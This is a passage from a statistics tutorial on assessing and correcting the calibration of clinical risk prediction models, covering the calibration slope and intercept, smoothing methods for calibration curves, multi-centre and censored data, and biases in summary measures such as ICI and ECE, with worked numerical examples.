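An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds of cancer by e^0.81 ≈ 2.25. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 0.25, a risk of 20%. The same shift raises a predicted risk of 40% to 60%, and one of 90% to 95%. At the ends of the confidence interval, a predicted 10% would become 17% or 23%. These corrected figures assume that the same shift applies to every woman, which is plausible for ADNEX because its slope is close to 1.

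A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low relative to the rest. A slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. One table in the supplement to the 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues mistakenly describes predictions with a slope above 1 as too extreme, but the main text and simulations are correct.

| Predictions | O:E ratio | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
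|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 1.000 | −0.001 | 1.006 |
| Logit + 0.75 | 0.678 | −0.751 | 1.006 |
| Logit − 1 | 1.941 | 0.999 | 1.006 |
| Logit × 2 (too extreme) | 1.338 | 0.631 | 0.503 |
| Logit ÷ 1.3 (too moderate) | 0.904 | −0.167 | 1.308 |
| Random ± 0.04 | 1.000 | −0.001 | 0.885 |

Adding a constant to every logit changes the O:E ratio and the calibration intercept but not the slope. Multiplying every logit by a constant changes all three, because it also changes the average predicted risk.

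A model's predictions can be right on average even when their spread is badly wrong. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, fitted a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack to 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died, and tested it on 38,642 others from the same study, GUSTO-I. The O:E ratio was 1.01 and the calibration intercept 0.019, but the slope was 0.72 (0.70 to 0.75). Predictions up to 15% were about right, but those above 20% were too high. The article's interval for the O:E ratio, 1.01 to 1.02, must be a mistake, because the interval for the calibration intercept (−0.026 to 0.064) includes 0, which corresponds to an O:E ratio of exactly 1.

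### Overfitting and shrinkage

A logistic model fitted by maximum likelihood always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on its own development data. Maximum likelihood makes the sum of (y − p) zero, and also the sum of x(y − p) for every predictor x. The linear predictor L is a constant plus a weighted sum of those predictors, so the sum of L(y − p) is also zero. Setting the sums of (y − p) and L(y − p) to zero gives the likelihood equations of the recalibration model at a = 0 and b = 1, so those values are its estimates.

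Other fitting methods lack this property. Penalised regression, which holds the weights closer to zero, generally gives a slope above 1 on the development data. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) shows that the property can also fail for models of ordered categories, such as stages of disease, when analysts check each category separately.

Overfitting lowers the calibration slope below 1 in new data. An estimated weight reflects both real associations and chance patterns in the development sample. The chance part spreads out the linear predictors but carries no information about new patients, so their outcomes rise less steeply with L than the model predicts. The random ± 0.04 in the simulation has the same effect, lowering the slope to 0.885 while leaving the average prediction correct.

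Developers can estimate this loss without a second sample. They draw a bootstrap sample from the development data, repeat the whole modelling procedure on it, including any predictor selection, and apply the resulting model to the original data. The model's calibration slope is typically below 1 in the original data, although it is 1 in the model's own bootstrap sample. The average slope in the original data over a few hundred repetitions estimates the slope in new patients from the same population.

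The developer can also use the corrected slope to improve the model. Multiplying every weight by it, known as uniform shrinkage, pulls the predictions back towards the average. With a slope of 0.8, weights of 0.50 and −0.30 become 0.40 and −0.24. The developer then re-estimates the model's constant so that the average prediction matches the event proportion. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* uses the slope in internal validation but omits the calibration intercept as less relevant there. That is reasonable for logistic regression, where the average prediction matches the event proportion by construction, but it may not match for a neural network or a model trained on artificially balanced data.

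A low slope in a validation sample doesn't prove overfitting, as the CRAN example shows. A rule of thumb estimates the shrinkage a model needs as (χ² − k)/χ², where χ² is the improvement in fit over a model without predictors and k is the number of estimated weights. The CRAN model has four weights and an improvement of 435.6, so the rule predicts a slope of 0.99. The observed slope was 0.82. Overfitting explains almost none of this shortfall, and the test data came from the same simulated process, so most of it must be chance.

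### Changes in prevalence and case mix

Suppose a calibrated model moves to a place where the event is less common, but people with the event look the same as before and so do people without it. By Bayes' theorem, every true risk then has its odds multiplied by the same factor. The calibration intercept changes by the difference between the logits of the two prevalences, and the slope stays at 1. For ovarian tumours, going from the 26% prevalence at oncology centres to the 10% elsewhere gives

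logit(0.10) − logit(0.26) = −2.20 + 1.05 = −1.15.

For a model that ignored the type of centre, a predicted risk of 20% would then correspond to an actual risk of about 7%. Correcting the intercept alone would fix this miscalibration.

A change in case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics, does not affect calibration if the model gives the true risk for every combination of characteristics and those risks stay the same. Older or sicker patients get higher predictions and have correspondingly more events, so the O:E ratio stays at 1, the intercept at 0 and the slope at 1, even though the prevalence and the AUROC may change.

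For an imperfect model, case mix affects the O:E ratio, the calibration intercept and the slope. Suppose the invented model has the same observed proportions of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at the next hospital, but the three groups there contain 200, 300 and 500 people instead of 500, 300 and 200. There are now 390 observed and 410 expected events. The O:E ratio falls from 1.04 to 0.95, the calibration intercept from 0.06 to −0.10 and the slope from 0.85 to 0.68. Each predicted risk corresponds to the same observed proportion in both hospitals, yet the first would report that the model underestimates risk and the second that it overestimates it.

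Real validations mix these effects. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% had it. A higher prevalence on its own would make predictions too low, but the calibration intercept was −1.04, so they were much too high. The Innsbruck patients' characteristics must have raised the predicted risks by more than the disease frequency rose. The slope was 0.63, so the predictions were also too extreme, and the researchers re-estimated all the weights.

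In *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), a model of disease activity had a calibration slope of 1.01 after correction for optimism in the development data but 0.78 (0.64 to 0.93) in external data. Overfitting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low external slope. The article suggests a difference in case mix as a possible cause, but the slope alone cannot confirm this, because predictors whose effects differ between the two populations would also lower it.

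### What the slope leaves out

The calibration slope alone does not measure calibration. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, traced the slope to Cox and found that he called it a measure of "spread" and never used the word calibration. They showed the problem with an equation that predicts the difference between blood pressure measured in a clinic and at home. Adding 30 mmHg to every prediction made them all too high, by 4 to 60 mmHg, but left the slope at 1.015.

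Stevens and Poppe also examined 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported a calibration slope. Twenty-five interpreted it as a measure of calibration, and 17 reported no other calibration measure. They would prefer a name such as "the Cox slope", and they advise against reporting either the slope or the intercept alone.

Part of their evidence comes from a study that left out each of 12 data sets on deep vein thrombosis in turn, in which the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC and only 0.016 with the E:O ratio. Twelve data sets are few, but the pattern makes sense. The 12 models shared most of their development data and so were probably much alike, and where outcomes rose more steeply with the linear predictor, both the slope and the AUROC were higher. The slope still isn't a measure of discrimination, since doubling every logit halves the slope and leaves the AUROC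 unchanged. The article prompted a letter to the journal, and the response, *Reply to “Calibration slope versus discrimination slope”* (2020), has the subtitle "validation stands on three feet, not two", which fits the view that spread is a separate property.

Reporting both numbers still leaves a gap. Consider 1,200 people with three predicted risks:

| Predicted risk | People | Expected events | Observed events | Observed proportion |
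|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 90 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 240 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 270 | 0.9 |

Expected and observed events both total 600, so the O:E ratio is 1 and the calibration intercept is 0. The errors of +30, −60 and +30 also add up to zero when weighted by the linear predictors of −1.386, 0 and 1.386, so the calibration slope is exactly 1. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 0, its best possible value, even though every predicted risk is wrong by 0.1. *X-CAL* (2021) makes the same point about models of survival time, for which some researchers report the slope of a straight line through the calibration curve.

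The invented data set has a milder version of this problem. Its joint test gave a p-value of 0.11, although chance could hardly explain the 120 events among the 300 people with a predicted risk of 0.3. Cox's equation can only shift and stretch the logits, but in these data the observed risk is above the predicted risk in the middle group and below it in the top group. Giving each group its own observed proportion adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood from −511.74 to −503.07. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 17.3, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

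The same restriction limits logistic recalibration, which replaces each predicted risk with the fitted risk from the joint model. Machine learning researchers use almost the same method under the name Platt scaling, and temperature scaling is the version that holds a at 0. In the invented data, logistic recalibration changes the predicted risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.125, 0.312 and 0.569. The Brier score falls from 0.1720 to 0.1706, so recalibration corrects less than a third of the miscalibration of 0.005. It also makes the one correct prediction wrong, since 10% of the people now given a risk of 12.5% have the event.

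## How is a smoothed calibration curve estimated?

Cox's recalibration equation cannot fit a calibration function that bends, like the one in the invented data. In those data, the three observed proportions were enough to estimate g(p), but a model with continuous predictors gives almost everyone a different risk. If only one woman in the ADNEX validation has a predicted risk of 0.237, her outcome alone gives almost no information about g(0.237).

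To estimate g(0.237), we have to use the outcomes of women with similar predicted risks, which is reasonable if g changes gradually. Most methods have a setting that controls how many of these women to include. Including too many flattens real bends in the curve, while including too few makes it follow random variation in the outcomes.

Eight people with made-up risks and outcomes are enough to show how several of the methods work.

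| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Event | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Grouped curves

The simplest method is to sort people by predicted risk, divide them into groups, and plot each group's observed proportion against its average predicted risk. Analysts often use ten groups of equal size. Others divide the 0-to-1 risk scale into intervals of equal width, which can leave some groups nearly empty.

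The choice of groups can change the conclusion. If we split the eight people into two groups of four, the average predicted risks are 0.16 and 0.64 and the observed proportions are 0.25 and 0.75, so the predictions look too low in both groups. If we split them at a risk of 0.5 instead, the upper group has three people with an average predicted risk of 0.72 and an observed proportion of 0.67, so the high predictions look slightly too high. Four groups of two give a meaningless zigzag of observed proportions: 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

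Larger samples reduce this problem, but each group's estimate still uses only that group's outcomes. Ten equal groups in the ADNEX validation would have about 89 women each. If half of the women in a group have cancer, the 95% interval for its observed proportion runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, compared ten groups with a smooth curve on 500 simulated data sets per scenario. Both methods showed the same shape on average, but the grouped estimates varied more between data sets.

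### Loess

Loess, short for locally estimated scatterplot smoothing, fits a small separate regression for each point on the curve. To find the height of the curve at 0.237, the software

1. takes the people whose predicted risks are nearest to 0.237, by default 75% of the sample;
2. gives each of them the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is the distance from 0.237 and D is the distance to the farthest person in the window;
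3. fits a line or a parabola to their outcomes, coded 0 and 1, by weighted least squares;
4. uses the fitted value at 0.237 as the height of the curve.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the height of the curve at each point is a weighted sum of the outcomes. The analyst chooses the span, which is the share of the sample in each window. With a span of 0.75, each window in the ADNEX data holds about 670 of the 894 women. The estimate is still local because the weights fall quickly with distance from the centre of the window. A woman halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way there has a weight of 0.02.

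Austin and Steyerberg tried spans of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 people. They recommended the default of 0.75 because it gave the least variable curves. But the models they tested were correctly specified, so the true curve was the diagonal, and heavy smoothing could do little harm because there was no bend to flatten. We can therefore learn little from this test about which span is best for a miscalibrated model.

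Least squares doesn't keep a loess curve between 0 and 1, and the ends of the curve are unreliable. In the worked example for the R package CalibrationCurves on CRAN, the test data include 500 people and the lowest predicted risk is 0.006. At that predicted risk, the loess curve has a height of 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.177.

Loess also cannot match a logistic shape exactly. In the simulations of *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, a loess curve fitted to the true risks showed a small error even when the predictions came from the true model.

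An older R function, lowess, can repeat the fit after reducing the weight of points far from the curve. This protects against outliers in ordinary data, but when the event is rare, the points far from the curve are the events, so analysts should set the number of repeats to zero.

### Splines and additive models

A spline curve extends Cox's equation by adding a bend:

logit g(p) = a + bL + cS(L),

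where L is the logit of the predicted risk. S(L) is a fixed function made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at chosen points called knots. In a restricted cubic spline, S(L) is a straight line beyond the outermost knots, which prevents wild swings at the ends. With three knots there is one extra coefficient, c, and if c = 0 the curve is the same as in logistic recalibration. Each further knot adds another term and another coefficient.

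Software estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, as in any logistic regression. Because the model works on the logit scale, the curve stays between 0 and 1. The R package pmcalibration can apply the spline to the predicted risks or to their logits, and according to its documentation, using the logits appears to work better.

The analyst must choose the number and positions of the knots. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation*, for example, places the outer knots at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predicted risks. With three knots, the curve can bend one way but cannot follow a sudden change within a narrow range of risks. Adding knots lets the curve follow such changes, but it also follows more chance variation.

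With a generalised additive model, the analyst does not have to choose an exact number of knots. The model allows the curve more bends than it should need and subtracts a penalty for wiggliness from the log-likelihood. The software estimates the size of the penalty from the data, so the curve is close to a straight line on the logit scale unless the data clearly support a bend.

### Kernel smoothing

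A kernel estimate is a weighted average of outcomes, with weights that fall as the distance from p increases:

g(p) ≈ sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights.

A common choice of weight is the bell curve exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance from p and h is the bandwidth. For the eight people, with h = 0.1 and p = 0.3, person 4 has a weight of 1, persons 3 and 5 have 0.61, person 2 has 0.14, and persons 1 and 6 have 0.04. The weights add up to 2.44, and the weights of the people who had the event add up to 0.74, so the estimate is 0.74/2.44 = 0.30. With h = 0.05, the estimate is 0.11, because person 4, who did not have the event, accounts for most of the total weight.

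Kernel averages are biased at the ends of the scale. For a perfectly calibrated model with predicted risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected height of the curve at p = 0 is about 0.08 instead of 0 when h = 0.1, because all the neighbours have higher risks. At p = 1 it is about 0.92 instead of 1. The curve therefore makes correct predictions look too extreme. Loess largely avoids this because a local line can follow the slope up to the edge.

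Kernels can also smooth over two variables at once. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026), written for insurers, suggests a heat map of average claims by premium and length of cover. The map shows whether customers who pay the same premium rate have different average claims depending on how long they are insured.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, the method behind the Niamey decomposition, finds the curve with the smallest squared error among all those that never fall as predicted risk rises. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which starts with each person's outcome and moves from the lowest to the highest predicted risk. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average and keeps pooling backwards until the values no longer decrease.

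| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool persons 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add person 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool persons 5 and 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The result is a staircase with heights of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Each step is a group, but the outcomes determine the boundaries, so two analysts with the same data always get the same curve. For this reason, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan recommended the method for calibration plots in 2021.

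The ends of the staircase tend to be too extreme. Person 1 has an estimate of 0 based on one outcome, and persons 7 and 8 have an estimate of 1 based on two. The curve also jumps between steps, although the true calibration function probably rises gradually. If the event proportion falls somewhere as the predicted risk rises, isotonic regression replaces the dip with a flat line.

### Tests of loess and comparisons with other smoothers

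In their main simulations, Austin and Steyerberg tested what kinds of error a loess curve can reveal. One set imitated a heart failure model in patients for whom its predictors matter less than they did in the development data, which is equivalent to a calibration slope below 1. The miscalibration was easy to see with a slope of 0.6 or 0.7 but very difficult to see with a slope of 0.9. If the intercept in Cox's equation is 0, a slope of 0.6 means that a predicted risk of 73% corresponds to an actual risk of 65%. With a slope of 0.9, the actual risk is 71%, a difference that noise can easily hide.

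In another set, they developed models with 11 predictors on samples of 200 to 10,000 people and tested them on new people. On the development data, the curves lay close to the diagonal even for small samples. On the new data, a model developed on 1,000 people, with about 13 events per predictor, was still clearly miscalibrated.

Some serious model faults left the calibration curve on the diagonal. When the model omitted a binary predictor and its interaction with a continuous predictor, the average curve showed no miscalibration, even in samples of 10,000. In the strongest case, however, the omission lowered the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.691. The omission added grouping loss, which a calibration curve cannot detect.

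These simulations compared loess with groups but not with other smoothers. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) used three smoothers on the same simulated data. The validation samples ranged from 250 to 4,000 people, with 1,000 repetitions per scenario. For each curve, they calculated the ICI, which is the curve's average distance from the diagonal.

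| Smoother | Average gap when the model is the true one | Average error in the gap when the model is miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Loess | 0.0245 | 0.0127 |
| Restricted cubic spline | 0.0230 | 0.0132 |
| Additive model | 0.0184 | 0.0109 |

The additive model did best in both situations, although the differences were small compared with the error that all three methods shared. The simulated true risks came from smooth logistic formulas, which suit a method that penalises wiggles. Isotonic regression was not compared, and it could not have fitted one scenario correctly because it cannot produce a curve that falls. In that scenario, the true logit was x + 0.5x² but the risk model used only x, so true risk rose as predicted risk fell among the sixth of people with the lowest x.

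In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) used real data on ovarian tumours to create a million synthetic patients for each of ten hospitals, with true risks from either a logistic regression or a random forest. They drew 1,000 validation samples per scenario and compared each hospital's estimated curve with its true one. With the logistic risks, a spline model that combined information from all the hospitals was always the most accurate or tied with a separate spline for each hospital. With the random forest risks, the same model was best in smaller samples, but loess was best when a hospital had more than 500 events.

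Software defaults reflect this disagreement. CalibrationCurves draws a loess curve unless the user asks for a spline, while pmcalibration uses an additive model by default. Restricted cubic splines in pmcalibration have five knots by default, although the main study of knots for survival data favours three.

On current evidence, a spline or an additive model on the logit scale is the safer choice for a validation sample with a few hundred events or fewer. Loess has an advantage in large samples, where it can show irregular shapes. Drawing two kinds of curve takes little effort, and if they differ over some range of risks, the data there are probably too sparse to determine the shape.

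### Confidence bands and the calibration belt

Most plots show a band around the curve, usually extending 1.96 standard errors above and below it at each predicted risk. This band is pointwise, meaning that it has a 95% chance of containing the true value of g(p) at any single predicted risk chosen in advance. The chance that it contains the whole true curve is lower. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model's predictions are divided into ten independent groups, each with a 95% interval, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the diagonal (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

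A simultaneous band contains the whole true curve with 95% probability. For a curve with three coefficients, it extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate on the logit scale. This is the square root of 7.81, the 95% cut-off of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the invented data, a curve with three coefficients passes exactly through the three observed proportions.

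| Predicted risk | Observed proportion | Pointwise 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.077 to 0.130 | 0.068 to 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.346 to 0.457 | 0.324 to 0.481 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.431 to 0.569 | 0.402 to 0.598 |

Both kinds of interval exclude the predicted risk at 0.3 and 0.6, though the simultaneous interval only just excludes 0.6.

The calibration belt, which Italian researchers developed to compare intensive care units, is a simultaneous band for a curve that extends Cox's equation. The method adds L², L³ and so on to the equation for as long as a likelihood-ratio test shows that the new term improves the fit. In the invented data, the L² term stays because it accounts for the likelihood-ratio statistic of 17.3 calculated earlier. The belt covers all curves of the resulting form that are compatible with the data. The predictions are too low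 where the belt lies entirely above the diagonal and too high where it lies entirely below.

No band corrects for errors caused by smoothing. For example, if a kernel estimate is too high at p = 0, the band around it is too high as well. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that common smoothers are approximately unbiased if the true curve is smooth, except near the lowest and highest predicted risks.

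### Reading the curve

Calibration plots have the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the estimated event proportion on the vertical axis. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the predictions are too low. The three simplest patterns follow from Cox's equation.

| Pattern | Height at 0.1 | Height at 0.5 | Height at 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits too low by 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 | A bow above the diagonal |
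| Predictions too extreme (slope 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | Flatter than the diagonal |
| Predictions too moderate (slope 1.5) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 | Steeper than the diagonal |

The first row uses the calibration intercept of ADNEX. The gap is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. The second pattern is typical of an overfitted model. The third is less common and is typical of an underfitted model.

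In the second and third rows, the curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5 because the joint intercept is 0. If an overfitted model's predictions are right on average, its curve instead crosses the diagonal near the average risk. When the event is rare, this crossing can be close to the lower left corner, and most of the curve then lies below the diagonal even though most patients' predicted risks are too low.

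A plot should also show how many people have each predicted risk, usually as a histogram along the bottom. Suppose five people have predicted risks above 0.6 and two of them have the event. The observed proportion is 0.40, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.85, so a steep drop in the curve there is no reason to distrust the model. Without a histogram, this drop may be the most striking feature of the plot.

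In Austin and Steyerberg's simulations of correctly specified models, the loess curves lay close to the diagonal where most people's risks were but scattered widely at the highest risks. When only 1% of people had the event, calibration was hard to judge from a sample of 500 or 1,000, which contained only about five or ten events. A simple precaution is to draw the curve only between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the predicted risks, as in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren, 2020).

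Separate histograms for people with and without the event also show discrimination, since they overlap less when the model separates the groups well. Judging the curve remains partly subjective, and Austin and Steyerberg acknowledge that two readers may disagree about how large a gap between predicted and observed risk matters.

### Patients from several hospitals

A single curve for patients from many hospitals can hide differences between the hospitals. If a model's predictions are too low in half of the hospitals and too high in the other half, the overall curve may lie on the diagonal even though the model is miscalibrated in every hospital.

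Barreñada and colleagues studied this problem with a version of ADNEX that omits CA125. Their data covered 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, which they combined into 14 centres of 38 to 360 patients. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. They proposed three methods:

- *Clustered groups.* Sort the patients in each centre into ten groups by predicted risk, then average the results for each group across the centres.
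- *Two-stage curves.* Fit a separate curve for each centre, then average their heights at 100 predicted risks from 0.01 to 0.99.
- *A mixed model.* Fit one logistic spline model to all the patients, with a shared curve and a deviation for each centre. The model pulls the curves of small centres towards the shared one.

The averages in the first two methods come from random-effects meta-analysis, which gives more weight to centres with more precise estimates and allows for real differences between centres. All three methods can also give a prediction interval, the range in which a new centre's curve should lie. A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in the average curve.

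For ADNEX, all the methods indicated that the predicted risks were too low. In simulations with 5 or 30 centres and 20 or 200 events per centre, the mixed model came closest to the true curve of an average centre. The two-stage method was also accurate if it used splines and the samples were large, but it did worst with loess. A spline fitted without accounting for centre was considerably less accurate, especially when the centres differed a lot. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the simple spline, because it estimates the curve for all patients together rather than the curve of an average centre.

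Every method usually gave prediction intervals that were too narrow, particularly in small samples and at risks far from the prevalence. The two-stage method with splines gave the best intervals overall. Barreñada and colleagues therefore recommend the two-stage method for the average curve and its prediction interval, and the mixed model for the curves of individual centres. CalibrationCurves uses this combination by default.

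### Incomplete follow-up

The curve is also harder to estimate when a model predicts death within ten years, because some patients leave the study earlier and nobody knows whether they were alive at ten years. Statisticians call this censoring. Counting these patients as survivors would make the observed risk too low, and leaving them out would make it too high.

The usual solution is to divide patients into groups and estimate each group's ten-year risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses the information from every patient up to the time they leave. Austin and colleagues examined two ways to get a smooth curve instead. One uses a Cox model, which describes how a predictor multiplies the rate of events at every moment (the hazard). The steps are as follows:

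1. Transform each predicted ten-year risk p into log(−log(1 − p)).
2. Fit a Cox model to the observed follow-up times, with a restricted cubic spline of the transformed risk as the predictor.
3. Use the fitted model to calculate the actual ten-year risk at each predicted risk.

The transformation log(−log(1 − p)) makes the curve easier to fit. In a Cox model, it equals a constant plus the linear predictor, so the relationship in step 2 is a straight line if the model being tested is a correct Cox model. The alternative, hazard regression, is more flexible and does not assume that the multiplication factor stays the same over time.

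Austin and colleagues compared splines with three, four and five knots in 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people. The three-knot spline had a smaller average gap from the diagonal than the four-knot spline in at least 77% of samples, and a smaller gap than the five-knot spline in at least 89%. The model in that test was correctly specified, which gave the least flexible curve an advantage. When the model omitted a squared term, hazard regression tended to come closer to the true curve than the three-knot spline.

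van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data*, adapted loess to censored data. They divide each observed event by the probability that a patient was still under observation at that time. If 60% of patients remained under observation at six years, a death at that point counts as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 deaths, to make up for similar deaths among the patients who had left. Everyone without an observed event counts as 0, and ordinary loess then smooths these values.

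In 2,000 simulated samples of 1,800 patients each, half of whom were lost within ten years, the average bias of the curve was between 0.002 and 0.004, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For a model with a curved pattern of miscalibration, the bias reached 0.051 at the highest risks.

The weights must reflect which patients leave the study. When van Klaveren and colleagues simulated higher dropout among older patients in data from a study of coronary artery disease, equal weights distorted the curve of mortality by age, and weights that depended on age corrected it. They did not compare the method with the Cox and hazard regression curves, so it is unclear which is best for a typical validation sample.

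## What do single-number summaries of miscalibration measure, and how are they biased?

A calibration curve shows at which predicted risks a model errs and in which direction. Curves are less practical for ranking many models or tracking one model across many hospitals, so analysts often reduce each curve to a single number that measures its distance from the diagonal. In small samples this number is usually too large, especially for well-calibrated models.

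### Six summaries of the same gaps

The common summaries all use the absolute gap between a person's predicted risk and the estimated event proportion at that risk. ECE averages the gaps over groups of people, ICI averages them along a smoothed curve, and the estimated calibration index (ECI) averages their squares. The ICI equals the area between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how many people have each predicted risk. *E50* and *E90* are the median and 90th percentile of the gaps from the smoothed curve, and *Emax* is the largest.

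In the invented data, 500 people have a gap of 0 and the other 500 have a gap of 0.1, which gives the ECE of 0.05 calculated earlier. The ICI is also 0.05 if the curve passes through the three observed proportions. E90 and Emax are 0.1, and the ECI is 0.005, the same as Murphy's reliability. The E50 is 0.05 by convention, because the median falls between the two halves of the sample. If the gaps stayed the same, adding one person with a predicted risk of 0.1 would change the E50 to 0, and removing one would change it to 0.1.

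The ECI comes from *A spline-based tool to assess and visualize the calibration* (2015), which dealt with models for several possible outcomes. Published values use at least three scales. pmcalibration reports the plain average of the squared gaps, 0.005 here. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* uses a scale from 0 to 100, which would give 0.5 for these data. Van Calster and colleagues divide the average by the value it would have if the model had no discrimination, which gives 0.005 / 0.0365 ≈ 0.14.

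A model with an ECI of only 1.67 out of 100 can be poorly calibrated, according to the sample size article. If the ECI is the average squared gap multiplied by 100, the typical gap is √0.0167 ≈ 0.13, which is large for most medical uses.

Papers also do not always distinguish ECE from ICI. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* describes a model for the population of Ontario. Smoothing took too long on so much data, so the researchers averaged the gaps over 100 groups, which gives an ECE, and called the result an equivalent of the ICI.

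### Different errors with the same summary

Here are three possible sets of outcomes for people with the invented model's predicted risks.

| Pattern | Observed at 0.1 | Observed at 0.3 | Observed at 0.6 | ECE | E90 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented data | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| All predictions slightly too low | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
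| Only the lowest predictions too low | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The ECE can't distinguish the three patterns. The first and third have the same values for all six summaries, even though half of the people in the third have twice the risk that the model predicts.

Absolute values discard the direction of the errors. In the invented data, the ECE is the sum of 0.03 from predictions that are too low and 0.02 from predictions that are too high. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.01, the difference between the event proportion and the average prediction. Reporting the two parts separately would require no extra data and would show the direction of the errors, but not where in the range of predictions they occur.

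### The folding bias

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated. In repeated validation samples, the estimated calibration curve at some predicted risk lies 0.02 above the diagonal half of the time and 0.02 below it the other half. The average error is 0, so the curve is unbiased at that risk. But its average distance from the diagonal is 0.02, because taking absolute values keeps the positive and negative errors from cancelling. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this the folding bias, because taking the absolute value folds the distribution of the estimated gap at zero.

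The size of the bias depends on the true gap e at a given predicted risk and on the standard error σ of the curve there. If the estimated gap is approximately normal, its absolute value has a folded normal distribution with mean

σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e × (2Φ(e/σ) − 1),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| True gap, in standard errors | Average estimated gap | Bias |
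|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

When the true gap is zero, the estimated absolute gap averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard errors. Averaging this over everyone in the sample gives the *noise floor*, the ICI or ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have on average.

For the invented data, the standard errors would be 0.013, 0.026 and 0.035 if the predicted risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 were all correct. The noise floor is then

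0.80 × (0.5 × 0.013 + 0.3 × 0.026 + 0.2 × 0.035) ≈ 0.017.

The measured ECE of 0.05 is about three times the noise floor, so most of it reflects real miscalibration. With 100 people instead of 1,000, the standard errors would be √10 times as large and the noise floor would be about 0.054, so an ECE of 0.05 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

Squared gaps are easier to correct for bias than absolute gaps. The expected square of an estimated gap is e² + σ², where e is the true gap and σ² is the variance of the estimate. The bias is therefore σ² regardless of e, so an analyst can estimate it and subtract it. The bias of an absolute gap depends on e, which is what we are trying to estimate.

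The smoother can add its own bias. For example, if it flattens a real bend in the curve, the estimated gap there may be too small, which offsets part of the folding bias.

### One model, four sample sizes

Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the GUSTO-I heart attack data, in which 7% of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. They set aside 32,000 patients for validation and fitted a logistic model with seven predictors to the remaining 8,830. They fitted a second model to only 500 of those 8,830 so that it would be poorly calibrated. They kept both models fixed and calculated the ICI in random validation samples of different sizes, repeating the whole procedure 100 times.

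| Validation patients | ICI × 1,000, model from 8,830 patients | ICI × 1,000, model from 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
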